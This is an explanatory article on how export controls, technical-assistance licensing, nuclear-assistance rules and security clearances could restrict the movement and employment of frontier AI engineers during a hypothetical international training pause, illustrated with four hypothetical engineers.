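# National restrictions on the movement and employment of AI experts

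## Why a training pause raises the question of holding engineers back

National restrictions on the movement and employment of AI experts are laws, contracts and official practices that limit what engineers may see at work, whom they may help, how soon they may start their next job, or whether they may leave the country. Most are older than modern AI. States devised them to keep weapons designs and sensitive technology at home, and employers used them to stop staff from taking trade secrets to rivals. Some now apply to people who build large AI models. China, for example, reportedly makes leading AI staff ask permission before they travel abroad.

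Proposals for a training pause have given these restrictions a possible new use. A training pause is an agreement among states to stop or cap the training of the most capable AI models. It would take away the work of several thousand highly skilled people in participating states, while non-participating states could legally offer them the same work immediately. This raises the question of whether participating states could stop those people from taking it, and whether they should.

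### What a pause would forbid

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The institute is a research group in Berkeley, California, whose staff expect superintelligent AI to threaten human survival. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards such systems, potentially for decades.

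The draft measures a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the run takes. It bans new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of existing models that takes more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need inspectors' approval, and smaller runs need no approval. The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. To make the ceiling enforceable, the draft requires any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. By default, sales of AI chips between participating states are approved, while chip sales to anyone outside and sales of the machines that make the chips are denied.

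Chip rules alone would soon lose their effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years. Article VIII of the draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and advances in chip manufacturing. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, is still allowed. States also promise not to assist prohibited research by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it.

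We can only guess which states would stay outside an agreement to pause training. Scher and colleagues think that a coalition including both the United States and China would attract nearly every other state. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a more pessimistic case, in which the NATO members and China sign and some other states keep a much smaller but real ability to build frontier models. In Finke's example, a state outside the agreement catches up by acquiring chips and building a data centre, which has taken as little as four months. That state would also need people who know how to use the chips and the data centre.

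As of early December 2026, no international training pause exists, and the nearest things to one are voluntary or cover something else. The accord that six American AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September consists of voluntary commitments on safety practices, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi have met three times this year. On AI, their first two meetings produced an agreement to communicate better about its risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In Shenzhen in November, they also reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement records it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and on the same trip Trump said he opposed "any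 form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Companies have slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic, which he heads, would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Dozens of engineers had already moved from expanding the models' abilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were following, UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had other work for these people, and it had just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market. During a halt of ten or twenty years, some labs may lack the work or the money to keep their engineers.

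### What the draft provides about people

The draft only briefly mentions engineers whose work on training frontier models has stopped because of the pause. The notes to Article IX refer to technical experts "who may find themselves unemployed as a result of this agreement" and, as a remedy, point to the International Science and Technology Center, which has paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research since 1994. Otherwise, Article IX relies on monitoring. Each state assigns an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who break the ban. American and Chinese officials may interview people who used to do restricted work, track their employment status, and place auditors inside former AI labs.

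Nothing in the fifteen articles or their notes bars a researcher from emigrating. The notes to Article VIII cite the American deemed-export rule as a way for a participating state to contain restricted research. That rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The notes also cover a case in which a company in one country hires an employee in a second who remotely operates chips in a third, and the draft would hold each country responsible for its own part. But if an engineer moves to a non-participating state and works on chips there, the home state has no part to be responsible for, unless its law applies to citizens abroad. Article XV has a similar gap, because a state that withdraws must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment but keeps its engineers.

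Most of the draft's provisions on movement would make it easier. Article X protects people who report violations and forbids reprisals against them, including "restriction of movement". States are to offer such people asylum and safe-conduct papers. As a precedent, the notes cite a 1992 American law that made up to 750 visas available to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Article XII does allow visa bans, but as pressure on those who defy the agreement. The protections for people who report violations are hard to reconcile with a general bar on leaving, because a government that can stop its AI engineers at the airport can also stop one who knows about its secret data centre.

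A later paper from the same institute, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), raises the worry about engineers who leave. It examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including through the failure of research restrictions. One way to enforce these restrictions is to track researchers and interview them regularly. Barnett warns that this becomes less effective if researchers move to countries where monitoring is hard or whose governments will not cooperate, because inspectors no longer know what they are doing. Once the restrictions fail, the paper says, what may follow is further algorithmic progress, training across scattered sites, and new kinds of AI that need less computing. Barnett rates the failure itself as difficult to reverse.

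Deterrence has the same weakness. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. The estimate covers only people who live under the prohibition, and the same work would be an ordinary job in a non-participating state. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance or building confidence in it, including whistleblower rewards, polygraphs and sting operations against researchers willing to join a covert project, but none of the 28 is a travel control.

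### How many people matter

Controls on individuals are practical only if they apply to few people. Scher and colleagues give several counts, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000 because each covers a different group.

| Group | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People to whom one lab head would entrust a very large computing budget for a frontier model | "sub-150" | A 2025 interview with David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab |
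| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field, with Luan's remark in support |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, rounded up |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | An estimate given without a derivation |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Staff totals of ten companies, which sum to 896,000 |
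| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face (8 million), students of a popular online course (4.8 million), professional programmers (47 million) |

The figure of 5,000 has the clearest derivation. OpenAI named 470 contributors to GPT-5, and Google named 1,135 to Gemini 1.5. The papers on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 list 559, 199, 177 and 168. The total is 2,708, which Scher and colleagues nearly double to allow for companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, that publish too little for their contributors to be counted. These lists are imprecise because they include people who contributed little and omit people who joined the company after the model was finished.

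Scher later gives "thousands or tens of thousands" as the plausible range, with tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. This is a judgement about where the number falls between the technical staff of the frontier companies and all software engineers, not a new count. Barnett also calls the population relatively small and cites the 2025 draft. The estimates therefore all come from one piece of work by one institute, which wants a halt and has reason to hope that a halt is enforceable. However, the contributor lists are public, so anyone can repeat the count.

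A small population makes controls easier to enforce, since a government could interview a few thousand people one by one. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without somebody noticing. But a state that had not joined the pause could recruit openly. If the 199 names on the DeepSeek-V3 paper are a guide to the team size needed for a near-frontier model, such a state would need about 4 percent of the 5,000. Controls that kept 95 percent of these people at home could therefore still let a whole team leave. How far that team would get with few chips, or with AI systems doing much of the research, is a separate question.

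### Written secrets and know-how

An engineer could take two kinds of things abroad, and a state can respond to each quite differently. The first is written secrets, which are files containing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), code, training data and records of experiments. These files can be very valuable and still easy to carry. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. But a file is also stored in a particular place, and its owner can encrypt it, log who opens it and search for copies. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters to make the weights harder to steal. Theft and trade secret law also applies to files fairly easily.

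Know-how is practical knowledge of how to train frontier models, including what people have never written down. Some of it is knowledge of what fails. Scher relays a report from industry practitioners that many ideas which do well in small experiments do poorly at scale, and that finding the promising ones takes larger and more expensive trials. An engineer who has watched fifty ideas fail can save a new employer the cost of testing them, without taking any files. Luan's "sub-150" figure refers to know-how in this sense, since it counts the people he would trust with the money.

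Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is hard when the know-how has already spread through private firms. In an appendix, they call for international coordination to keep "tacit knowledge" from groups of concern, but they don't suggest how to do it. A state can't make engineers forget what they have learned, so controls on know-how end up as controls on what those engineers can do next.

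An engineer's know-how also loses value as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a training recipe from three years ago is about 27 times less efficient than the current one, so a rule that delays an engineer's move by a year or two makes their knowledge much less useful to the new employer. If a pause really stopped the research, that knowledge would still be close to the best available when the delay ended.

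### Four points of control and four engineers

A state can act on an engineer at four points.

- **Access to information.** The state decides who sees the technology in the first place. Deemed-export rules work this way, and so do security clearances, by which a government decides that a person may see classified information and attaches duties to the permission. For an engineer who already knows how to train a frontier model, only the attached duties still matter.
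- **Service to a foreign party.** A technical-assistance control requires a licence before a person helps certain foreign parties or projects, wherever the help is given. It can apply to a video call from a kitchen in San Francisco as well as to a desk abroad.
- **The next job.** A noncompete clause bars a former employee from working for competitors for a set time, and garden leave keeps the person on the payroll, without work, through a long notice period. These are tools of employers. The state's part is to decide whether its courts will enforce them.
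- **The border.** Under a travel-approval rule the engineer must obtain permission before each trip abroad. An exit ban is an official order, enforced at the border, that a named person may not leave.

Who the engineer is matters as much as the type of control. In a hypothetical case, the United States, China and the United Kingdom have all joined a pause. Four people who trained frontier models until the pause began now each have an offer from a lab in a state that has not joined.

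Ana is a US citizen at a lab in San Francisco. Bo works at the same lab and knows the same things, but he is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, so American law applies to him differently, and China may also have some power over him. Chen is a Chinese citizen at a lab in Hangzhou, so China has authority over Chen, the lab and the border. Dev is an Indian citizen at a lab in London, and his contract contains a noncompete clause. Under Finke's assumption about who signs, India would be outside the pause, so Dev could leave it by going home.

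## Deemed exports and licences for technical help abroad

Before the lab shows Bo something new, US export law requires it to check whether showing him counts as an export to China. The lab can show Ana the same thing without checking, but other rules limit the work she may do for foreigners, even after she has moved abroad. Both sets of rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

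### What counts as a deemed export

Under section 734.13 of the EAR, exports include shipping a machine out of the country and releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The second kind is called a deemed export. It does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs and a person can't easily read. Bo might therefore be free to use a program whose source code the lab isn't allowed to show him.

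The EAR define technology as the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or to operate, install, maintain or repair it. This information can be in a manual, a drawing, a formula or a conversation, so know-how can become technology in the legal sense as soon as somebody explains it. Under section 734.15, technology or source code is released when a foreign person learns it by inspecting an item, or when people exchange it in speech or writing, for example by drawing a manufacturing process on a whiteboard for a foreign colleague. Walking a visitor through a chip plant is not a release if the visitor learns nothing technical. BIS settled much of this vocabulary in a 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, partly to align it with the separate regulations on arms exports.

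A release counts as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For Bo, that is China. If he had become a Canadian citizen before he moved to San Francisco, the same whiteboard session would count as an export to Canada, and exports to Canada need a licence far less often.

Permanent residents of the United States fall outside the rule because the EAR do not define them as foreign persons. BIS's guidance page, *Deemed exports*, states that the regulations do not apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* adds "protected individuals", a category that includes refugees and people with asylum. The category comes from the part of immigration law that forbids employers to reject certain workers because of their citizenship. Because the export rule uses the same category, employers can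 comply with it without rejecting workers whom immigration law protects.

On the day Bo receives a green card, the lab can show him everything it shows Ana, which is a little strange because he still has the same Chinese passport and relatives in China.

### From job offer to visa petition

Suppose that the lab has just offered Bo the job and he needs a work visa. The lab would go through the following steps.

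1. It establishes his status. Bo is a Chinese citizen with no green card and no refugee status, so a release to him is an export to China.
2. It lists what the job would show him, and sets aside whatever is already public or comes from research meant for open publication.
3. It classifies the rest. The Commerce Control List gives each listed item a classification number, such as 3E001, where 3 stands for electronics and E for technology. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list falls into a residual class, EAR99, which seldom needs a licence.
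4. It looks up whether the classification requires a licence for China, and then whether the requirement applies to deemed exports at all. Many do, but several important ones do not.
5. It signs the visa petition. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, a research employer's guide for its own staff, describes the attestation on Form I-129. For certain classes of work visa, the employer must certify whether it will need a licence to release technology to the worker. An employer that needs one also promises to keep the technology from the worker until it has the licence.

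If a licence is needed, the lab applies to BIS and restricts Bo's access to the relevant rooms, files and meetings while it waits. In the Consortium's example, explaining infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in New Mexico may need the same permission as sending it to China.

Whether Bo needs a licence depends on which team he joins. If he trains language models, the lab finds that no control-list entry covers the methods he will learn, and it can certify that no licence is needed. If the lab also designs chips with gate-all-around transistors, a structure used in the most advanced processors, joining that team would require a licence. According to section 742.6 of the EAR (eCFR, *Regional stability*), BIS reviews such applications for China with a presumption of denial.

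BIS introduced this control in September 2024, together with controls on quantum computing. It exempted most foreign staff whom the affected companies already employed on 6 September 2024, and the exemption covers future versions of the same technology. Chinese citizens who worked on gate-all-around chips were not exempt, but BIS covered them with a separate general licence. The exemption meant that companies did not have to remove engineers mid-project. Removing them would have gained the government little, because they already knew the technology. A government that starts a training pause would face the same problem, since nearly everyone it is concerned about would already have the relevant knowledge.

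### Published information and fundamental research

The second step excludes much technology from the EAR. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology is "published", and so outside the EAR, once the public can obtain it and freely pass it on. A library book, a talk at an open conference and a file on a public website all qualify. Section 734.8 also excludes technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons.

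A Chinese doctoral student at an American university can therefore learn to train a language model, debug the training code with a supervisor and write a paper about it without anyone applying for a licence. The rules don't cover the open weights of DeepSeek-V3 either. But frontier labs keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so the research exclusion doesn't cover those methods or the labs' unpublished records of ideas that failed at scale.

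The exclusion for published information is a serious weakness for a training pause. A company can take its own unclassified technology out of the EAR by posting it online. If BIS put training methods on the control list, the lab would need a licence to explain them to Bo in a meeting, but could still publish them on its blog without one. The United States would need a restriction on publication that the EAR do not contain to keep the draft treaty's promise not to publish prohibited research, and American courts would examine that restriction closely under the First Amendment.

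### Which AI knowledge the rules cover now

For 22 months the EAR contained one entry written specifically for frontier AI models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control, classified as 4E091, on the weights of advanced closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is a hundred times the ceiling in the draft treaty and about 33 times the computing used for DeepSeek-V3. Exporting such weights to any country would have needed a licence, with a presumption of denial for users based outside a short list of trusted countries.

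The threshold could also rise. According to the eCFR text, the entry did not cover a model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, so each stronger open release could free some closed models from the control. The reasoning was that a licence requirement achieves little when anyone can download an equally good model.

Even in full force, the entry would hardly have affected Bo. It exempted deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies based in the trusted countries, so an American lab could have kept giving its foreign staff access to the weights. An engineer who left the weights behind could also have taken a job elsewhere and trained another model.

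BIS never enforced the January rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The text stayed in the regulations, and lawyers were unsure which parts still mattered. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that BIS later had to explain that one older chip requirement, which the January rule had moved to a different section, was still in force. The entry on model weights was still in the regulations in June 2026.

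BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the January rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists 4E091 among the parts that BIS removed, so weights no longer have their own entry on the control list.

US controls on AI chips cover the technology for designing and making the chips as well as the chips themselves, but they do not restrict what a Chinese engineer may learn at an American chip company. Paragraph (a)(6)(iv) of section 742.6 says that the licence requirements for advanced-computing and chip-making items "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports". (A deemed reexport is the equivalent release in a third country.) These requirements therefore allow a Chinese citizen in California to help design an AI chip that the employer needs a licence to sell to China.

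The June 2026 text contained that exclusion. The November rule amended other parts of the same paragraph, but the exclusion probably survived, because National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) goes through what BIS removed and kept and mentions no change to deemed exports. Bo would need a licence for gate-all-around chips and some quantum technology because they come under a different paragraph.

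#### Newer rules and bills

The November rule itself requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, or roughly 760 H100s. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also applies when the data centre's customer is based elsewhere but trains models for a Chinese company. If Ana took a job with such a customer, the rule could deprive her employer of chips, but it would not require her to get a licence for the job.

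WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS had the legal authority for all of this. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have supplied the authority, but the bill has not become law. A rule on AI know-how would raise the same question where it restricted services, but less so where it restricted technology, which the EAR clearly cover.

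Some members of Congress have proposed restricting people more directly. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would ban exports of AI technology to China and bar Americans from AI research there or with Chinese partners. An earlier bill, the ENFORCE Act of 2024, would have let the Commerce Department require licences for what Americans do with certain AI systems abroad, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. The Hawley bill would be of little use in the hypothetical pause, because China has joined the pause and the states that matter would be those outside it.

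BIS could restrict know-how without waiting for Congress. Section 742.6 describes a temporary series, 0Y521, for technology that is not yet on the control list but gives the United States "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage", or that the government wants to control for foreign-policy reasons. With the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, BIS could add unpublished methods of training frontier models to this series. A licence requirement would then apply to every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. It would include deemed exports, so the lab would need permission to teach the methods to a French or an Indian engineer as well as to Bo. The listing lasts one year and can be extended twice, by a year each time, if the United States has also proposed the control to its partners. A pause of ten or twenty years would need a permanent entry, or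 a senior official's finding that a longer extension serves the national interest.

### What US persons may do for others

A technical-assistance control applies to the person giving the help. The main example in the EAR is section 744.6, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (eCFR). Under it, US persons need a licence to support work on nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons in the countries each ban covers. They also need one to support plants that make ingredients for chemical weapons, or military intelligence in China, Russia and several other states.

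"Support" includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit the forbidden activity, even if they ship nothing and reveal no secrets. The chip provisions in the same section exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, but the weapons provisions do not. An American who helps a foreign missile programme using only textbook physics therefore still needs a licence, which BIS must refuse if the help would make a material contribution.

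US persons include American companies, anyone physically in the United States, and citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals wherever they are. Bo is therefore a foreign person when the lab shows him technology and a US person when he helps somebody else. He stops being a US person when he leaves the country. The deemed-export rule does not apply to green-card holders, but section 744.6 does, both in the United States and abroad.

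#### The chip rule of October 2022

BIS first used this power on a large scale against China's chip industry. In October 2022, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* announced that certain activities by US persons in support of advanced chip production in China would need a licence. *US Drops New Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, listed "1 new immense restriction on US person activities" among the rule's effects. Making chips is not on the list of forbidden weapons work, so BIS relied on a provision that lets it notify people that an activity "could involve" support for such work. It argued that advanced chips help to develop weapons of mass destruction.

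The restriction covers only people who authorise shipments of certain items to advanced Chinese chip plants, deliver the items or service them. It excludes clerical work, as National Law Review noted, and development or production work that is not directly related to providing or servicing particular items. An American who designed circuits for a Chinese company but never approved a delivery or repaired a machine could have a good argument that the rule did not cover the job.

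Most companies stopped the work rather than make that argument. Within days, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. American equipment makers withdrew engineers from Yangtze Memory, a large Chinese chipmaker. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 US citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, all of whom now had to work out whether their jobs were legal. At least one eventually changed his citizenship and kept his job. Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC, had been a US citizen, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese.

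These accounts are good evidence that a licence requirement can make people leave certain jobs very quickly, particularly when the employer also has something to lose, as ASML did because it needed American permission for other parts of its business. They are weaker evidence about people whose employer wants them to stay and has no American business to protect, which could be true of a lab in a non-participating state.

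The chip provisions now exempt people who work for a company based in the United States or a listed friendly country, unless the company's majority owner is based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. A freelancer can therefore be exempt when working for a Dutch client but need a licence to do the same work for a Chinese one. A training pause could use the same design, letting Americans work freely for employers based in participating states but requiring a licence to do frontier training for anyone else.

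#### The guidance of May 2025

BIS published guidance on training AI models the same day it announced that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule. It warned US persons that they may need a licence for any support, including employment, that they know will help train a model for a company based in China or another embargoed country. The warning applies only if they also know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

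The guidance therefore covers the right activity but keeps the old list of forbidden purposes. An American who joins a commercial chatbot company in Beijing would need a licence under it only if she knew that one of those purposes was involved. Proving what she knew could be hard, since the same general-purpose model can answer a shopper's questions and sort an intelligence agency's intercepts.

Widening the list is partly a matter for Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, names the subjects on which the government may regulate US persons' activities. These include nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence, but not commercial model training. BIS could reason as it did in 2022 and find that training frontier models "could involve" support for weapons. That finding would be easier to defend for work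 with a state that has a weapons programme than for work with a start-up in a friendly country that had merely declined to join the pause.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear engineers are already subject to a broader control. Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Department of Energy administers, requires authorisation before anyone under US jurisdiction provides certain kinds of help to nuclear activities abroad. It covers civilian power reactors, so the government need not show that anyone intends to build a bomb. Technical assistance under Part 810 includes instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting services, a list that is close to a legal definition of know-how.

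The Department has authorised most such help in advance for a list of approved countries. For other countries, including China, the engineer or the employer must apply for specific authorisation. Part 810 also covers the transfer of nuclear technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. It excludes public information and fundamental research. Section 744.6 of the EAR does not apply to activities covered by Part 810.

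The government has enforced Part 810 against an individual. Allen Ho, a naturalised American and nuclear engineer, recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state-owned power company with reactor technology, without authorisation from the Department of Energy. He pleaded guilty to a conspiracy charge in January 2017 and received a two-year prison sentence. The work was for a civilian power programme, and much of it was advice from experienced people.

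An AI version could work the same way, with participating states as the approved countries and specific authorisation required for help to anyone else. But Part 810 is based on the Atomic Energy Act, which explicitly gives the executive power over this kind of help, and no such statute exists for AI. Nuclear help is also easier to notice, because a reactor takes years to build and its owner is usually a large utility that foreign governments already watch. An AI engineer can advise a training team by video call, and a monitor may see only that two software companies have a consulting contract.

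### Residence and foreign ties in Japan and Australia

Other countries have different rules on whose access to technology requires a licence. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act bases its rule mainly on residence. A foreign engineer normally counts as a resident after six months in the country, or immediately on starting work at an office there, so Bo would usually be outside the basic rule from his first day at a Tokyo office. Since May 2022, however, Japan has also required licences for releases to residents under strong foreign influence, such as people who work under contract for a foreign government or receive a large part of their income from one. This requirement can apply to Japanese citizens, whereas the American deemed-export rule never applies to American citizens.

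Australia moved closer to the American model in 2024 by making it an offence to supply listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. The rule does not apply to citizens or permanent residents, and it has broad exemptions for the United States, the United Kingdom and about 25 other countries. A separate offence covers services that Australians provide abroad in connection with military goods.

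Japan's test of foreign ties would suit a pause better than a nationality test, because the worry is whom an engineer will work for next. But it identifies only existing ties, so an idled engineer with no foreign income or contract would pass it until a lab abroad made an offer.

### Ana and Bo when the pause begins

The deemed-export rule has little effect on Bo once a pause begins, because it applies only to what the lab has not yet shown him, and a lab that has stopped training has few new things to show. The rule could have kept the lab's methods from him only if it had covered them when he was hired, but then he could not have done his job.

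Ordinary export rules could still apply to him in theory. The EAR cover American technology abroad, and explaining it aloud counts as a release. If BIS had put training methods on the control list, Bo would need a licence to explain his old lab's unpublished recipe to a new employer in India. But prosecutors would have to show that what he said in Bangalore was the lab's technology, and not the general skill of an experienced engineer. Present policy also favours granting him a licence, since section 742.6 sets "a general policy of approval" for applications for India, even for military uses, with exceptions for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work. BIS wrote that policy for a friendly country, and India could stay friendly without joining the pause.

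The technical-assistance control in section 744.6 would suit Ana's case much better if it were rewritten. It currently would not stop her from joining a commercial lab in India, because ordinary model training is not on its list of forbidden work. A new paragraph could require US persons to get a licence for any job they know will assist a training run above the treaty's ceiling for an employer outside the participating states. Ana would then break the law by doing such a job without a licence, even if she revealed no secrets. Investigators could prove the case from a contract, a payslip or her name on a technical report. As a US citizen, she would still be bound by the rule in Bangalore and could face up to 20 years in prison under the Export Control Reform Act, but an American court could imprison her only if she came back or another country handed her over.

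The same paragraph would bind Bo only until he left the United States. If he flew from San Francisco to Bangalore, he would no longer be a US person, and only China could bind him through his citizenship. Covering two colleagues with the same knowledge would therefore take both an American rule and a Chinese one. Participating states could agree to require licences of their own citizens wherever they worked. The 2025 draft does not spell out this duty.

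## Security clearances and duties that outlast the job

Some of the duties that come with a security clearance last for life, whereas an export licence covers one transfer or one job. Giving AI lab staff clearances is therefore an obvious way to try to stop know-how from leaving. How useful this would be in a training pause depends on which duties continue after the work stops.

### How an American engineer gets a clearance

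Ana can't apply for a clearance herself, and neither can her lab. Under the rules for private contractors (eCFR, Title 32, Part 117), a government agency or an already cleared company must first sponsor the lab, and the lab must need classified information for government work. The lab must also be an American legal entity based in the United States. Its most senior manager and its security officers need clearances, and the government checks whether a foreign owner could use the lab to get classified information.

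The lab can then put Ana forward for a clearance if she needs access to do the work. She completes Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about her relatives, travel, debts and past conduct, and gives her fingerprints. Investigators check the records and may interview her and people who know her. Some agencies add a polygraph test. An adjudicator then decides whether her access is clearly consistent with national security. If she is cleared, she must sign a secrecy agreement in front of a witness before she sees any classified information, and she may see only what her task requires.

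A company may request clearances for only as few people as the work requires, and the rules forbid it to build up "a cache of cleared employees". This would make it difficult for a government to put all 5,000 or so frontier engineers under clearance duties before a pause, since most of them would not be working with government secrets.

The process also takes months. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported in 2026 that the average Top Secret case for a contractor's employee took 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. The average Secret case took 197 days. These averages include the slowest cases, so they aren't directly comparable with older official figures, which left those cases out.

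On the older measure, investigations have become much faster. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts the average Top Secret-level investigation at 67 days in the spring of 2026, down from 157 in the summer of 2025. Before that, the average time for a first Top Secret clearance had been rising since fiscal year 2022, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The main investigating agency had well over 100,000 cases pending in mid-2026, so 5,000 AI engineers would have added less than 5 percent to the queue, and capacity would not be the main obstacle.

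#### Citizenship and foreign ties

Bo could not get a clearance. Executive Order 12968 reserves them for US citizens, as ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* explains. A green card would free him from the deemed-export rule but would not make him eligible for a clearance. The one exception is a Limited Access Authorization, for a non-citizen with a rare skill that a contract urgently needs and no available citizen can supply. It never covers Top Secret material, nuclear weapons data, intelligence information, or anything the government has not approved for release to the holder's own country, which for Bo is China.

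If Bo became an American, he would have the same formal eligibility as a citizen by birth, according to ClearanceJobs' *Can a Non-Citizen Work in a National Security Job* (2020), but he would probably find adjudication harder. The government judges applicants under thirteen guidelines, known as SEAD 4, which cover matters from debt to drug use. The Department of Energy (2017) adopted the same guidelines for its own clearances. Tully Legal's *Understanding Guideline B* explains that Guideline B, on foreign influence, covers contacts abroad as well as business, financial and property interests. The concern is that a foreign government could put pressure on an applicant through, for example, a parent or property abroad. Adjudicators consider which country is involved, how close the tie is, and how deep the applicant's roots in the United States are.

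In practice Guideline B particularly affects naturalised citizens and the children of immigrants, as Henderson (2019) noted, along with people who marry or live with foreigners. Guideline C covers conduct that favours another country. In February 2026 a Defense Department administrative judge found nothing disqualifying against an applicant under Guideline C but held that the Guideline B concerns remained (Foreman, 2026, *ISCR Case No. 24-02253*). An applicant can therefore be refused a clearance because of foreign ties without having favoured another country.

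### Travel approval while the clearance lasts

Americans with security clearances already need approval for private trips abroad. *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a 2016 order from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires them to submit an itinerary and obtain approval before they travel. They must report any departure from the itinerary, or any unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico, within five business days of their return. A layover counts as a trip abroad if the traveller leaves the airport's transit zone, according to ClearanceJobs' *Border Hops and Layover Jaunts* (2026). Agencies may impose stricter rules, including prohibitions.

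Cleared people must also report close or continuing contact with foreigners, and those with Top Secret access must report foreign bank accounts, property, citizenship and business interests. The government also automatically checks their criminal, financial and other records. This "continuous vetting" covers nearly a million employees of contractors, and in June 2026 it almost completely replaced reinvestigating people every few years.

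The usual penalty for ignoring the travel rule is losing the clearance, and often the job that depends on it. Airport officials do not check for the approval, so the rule deters only people who want to keep their access. An engineer without work who has an offer from abroad may no longer need hers. The rule also applies only while a person has access or holds a sensitive post. Afterwards, she may emigrate, become a citizen of another country and work for a foreign company, unless a separate law forbids the particular job. Some other countries have barred people who know state secrets from leaving, but an American clearance carries no such condition.

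### What remains after the job

The standard secrecy agreement, Form 312, binds the signer for life not to disclose classified information without authorisation. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also agree to submit what they write about it for review before publication. Under the Espionage Act, a former employee who passes national defence information to someone with no right to it can face ten years in prison or more, even if they never signed an agreement.

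All these duties concern information. If Ana had once held a clearance for a government project, she could start at the lab in Bangalore the week after she left San Francisco, as long as she kept the project's secrets.

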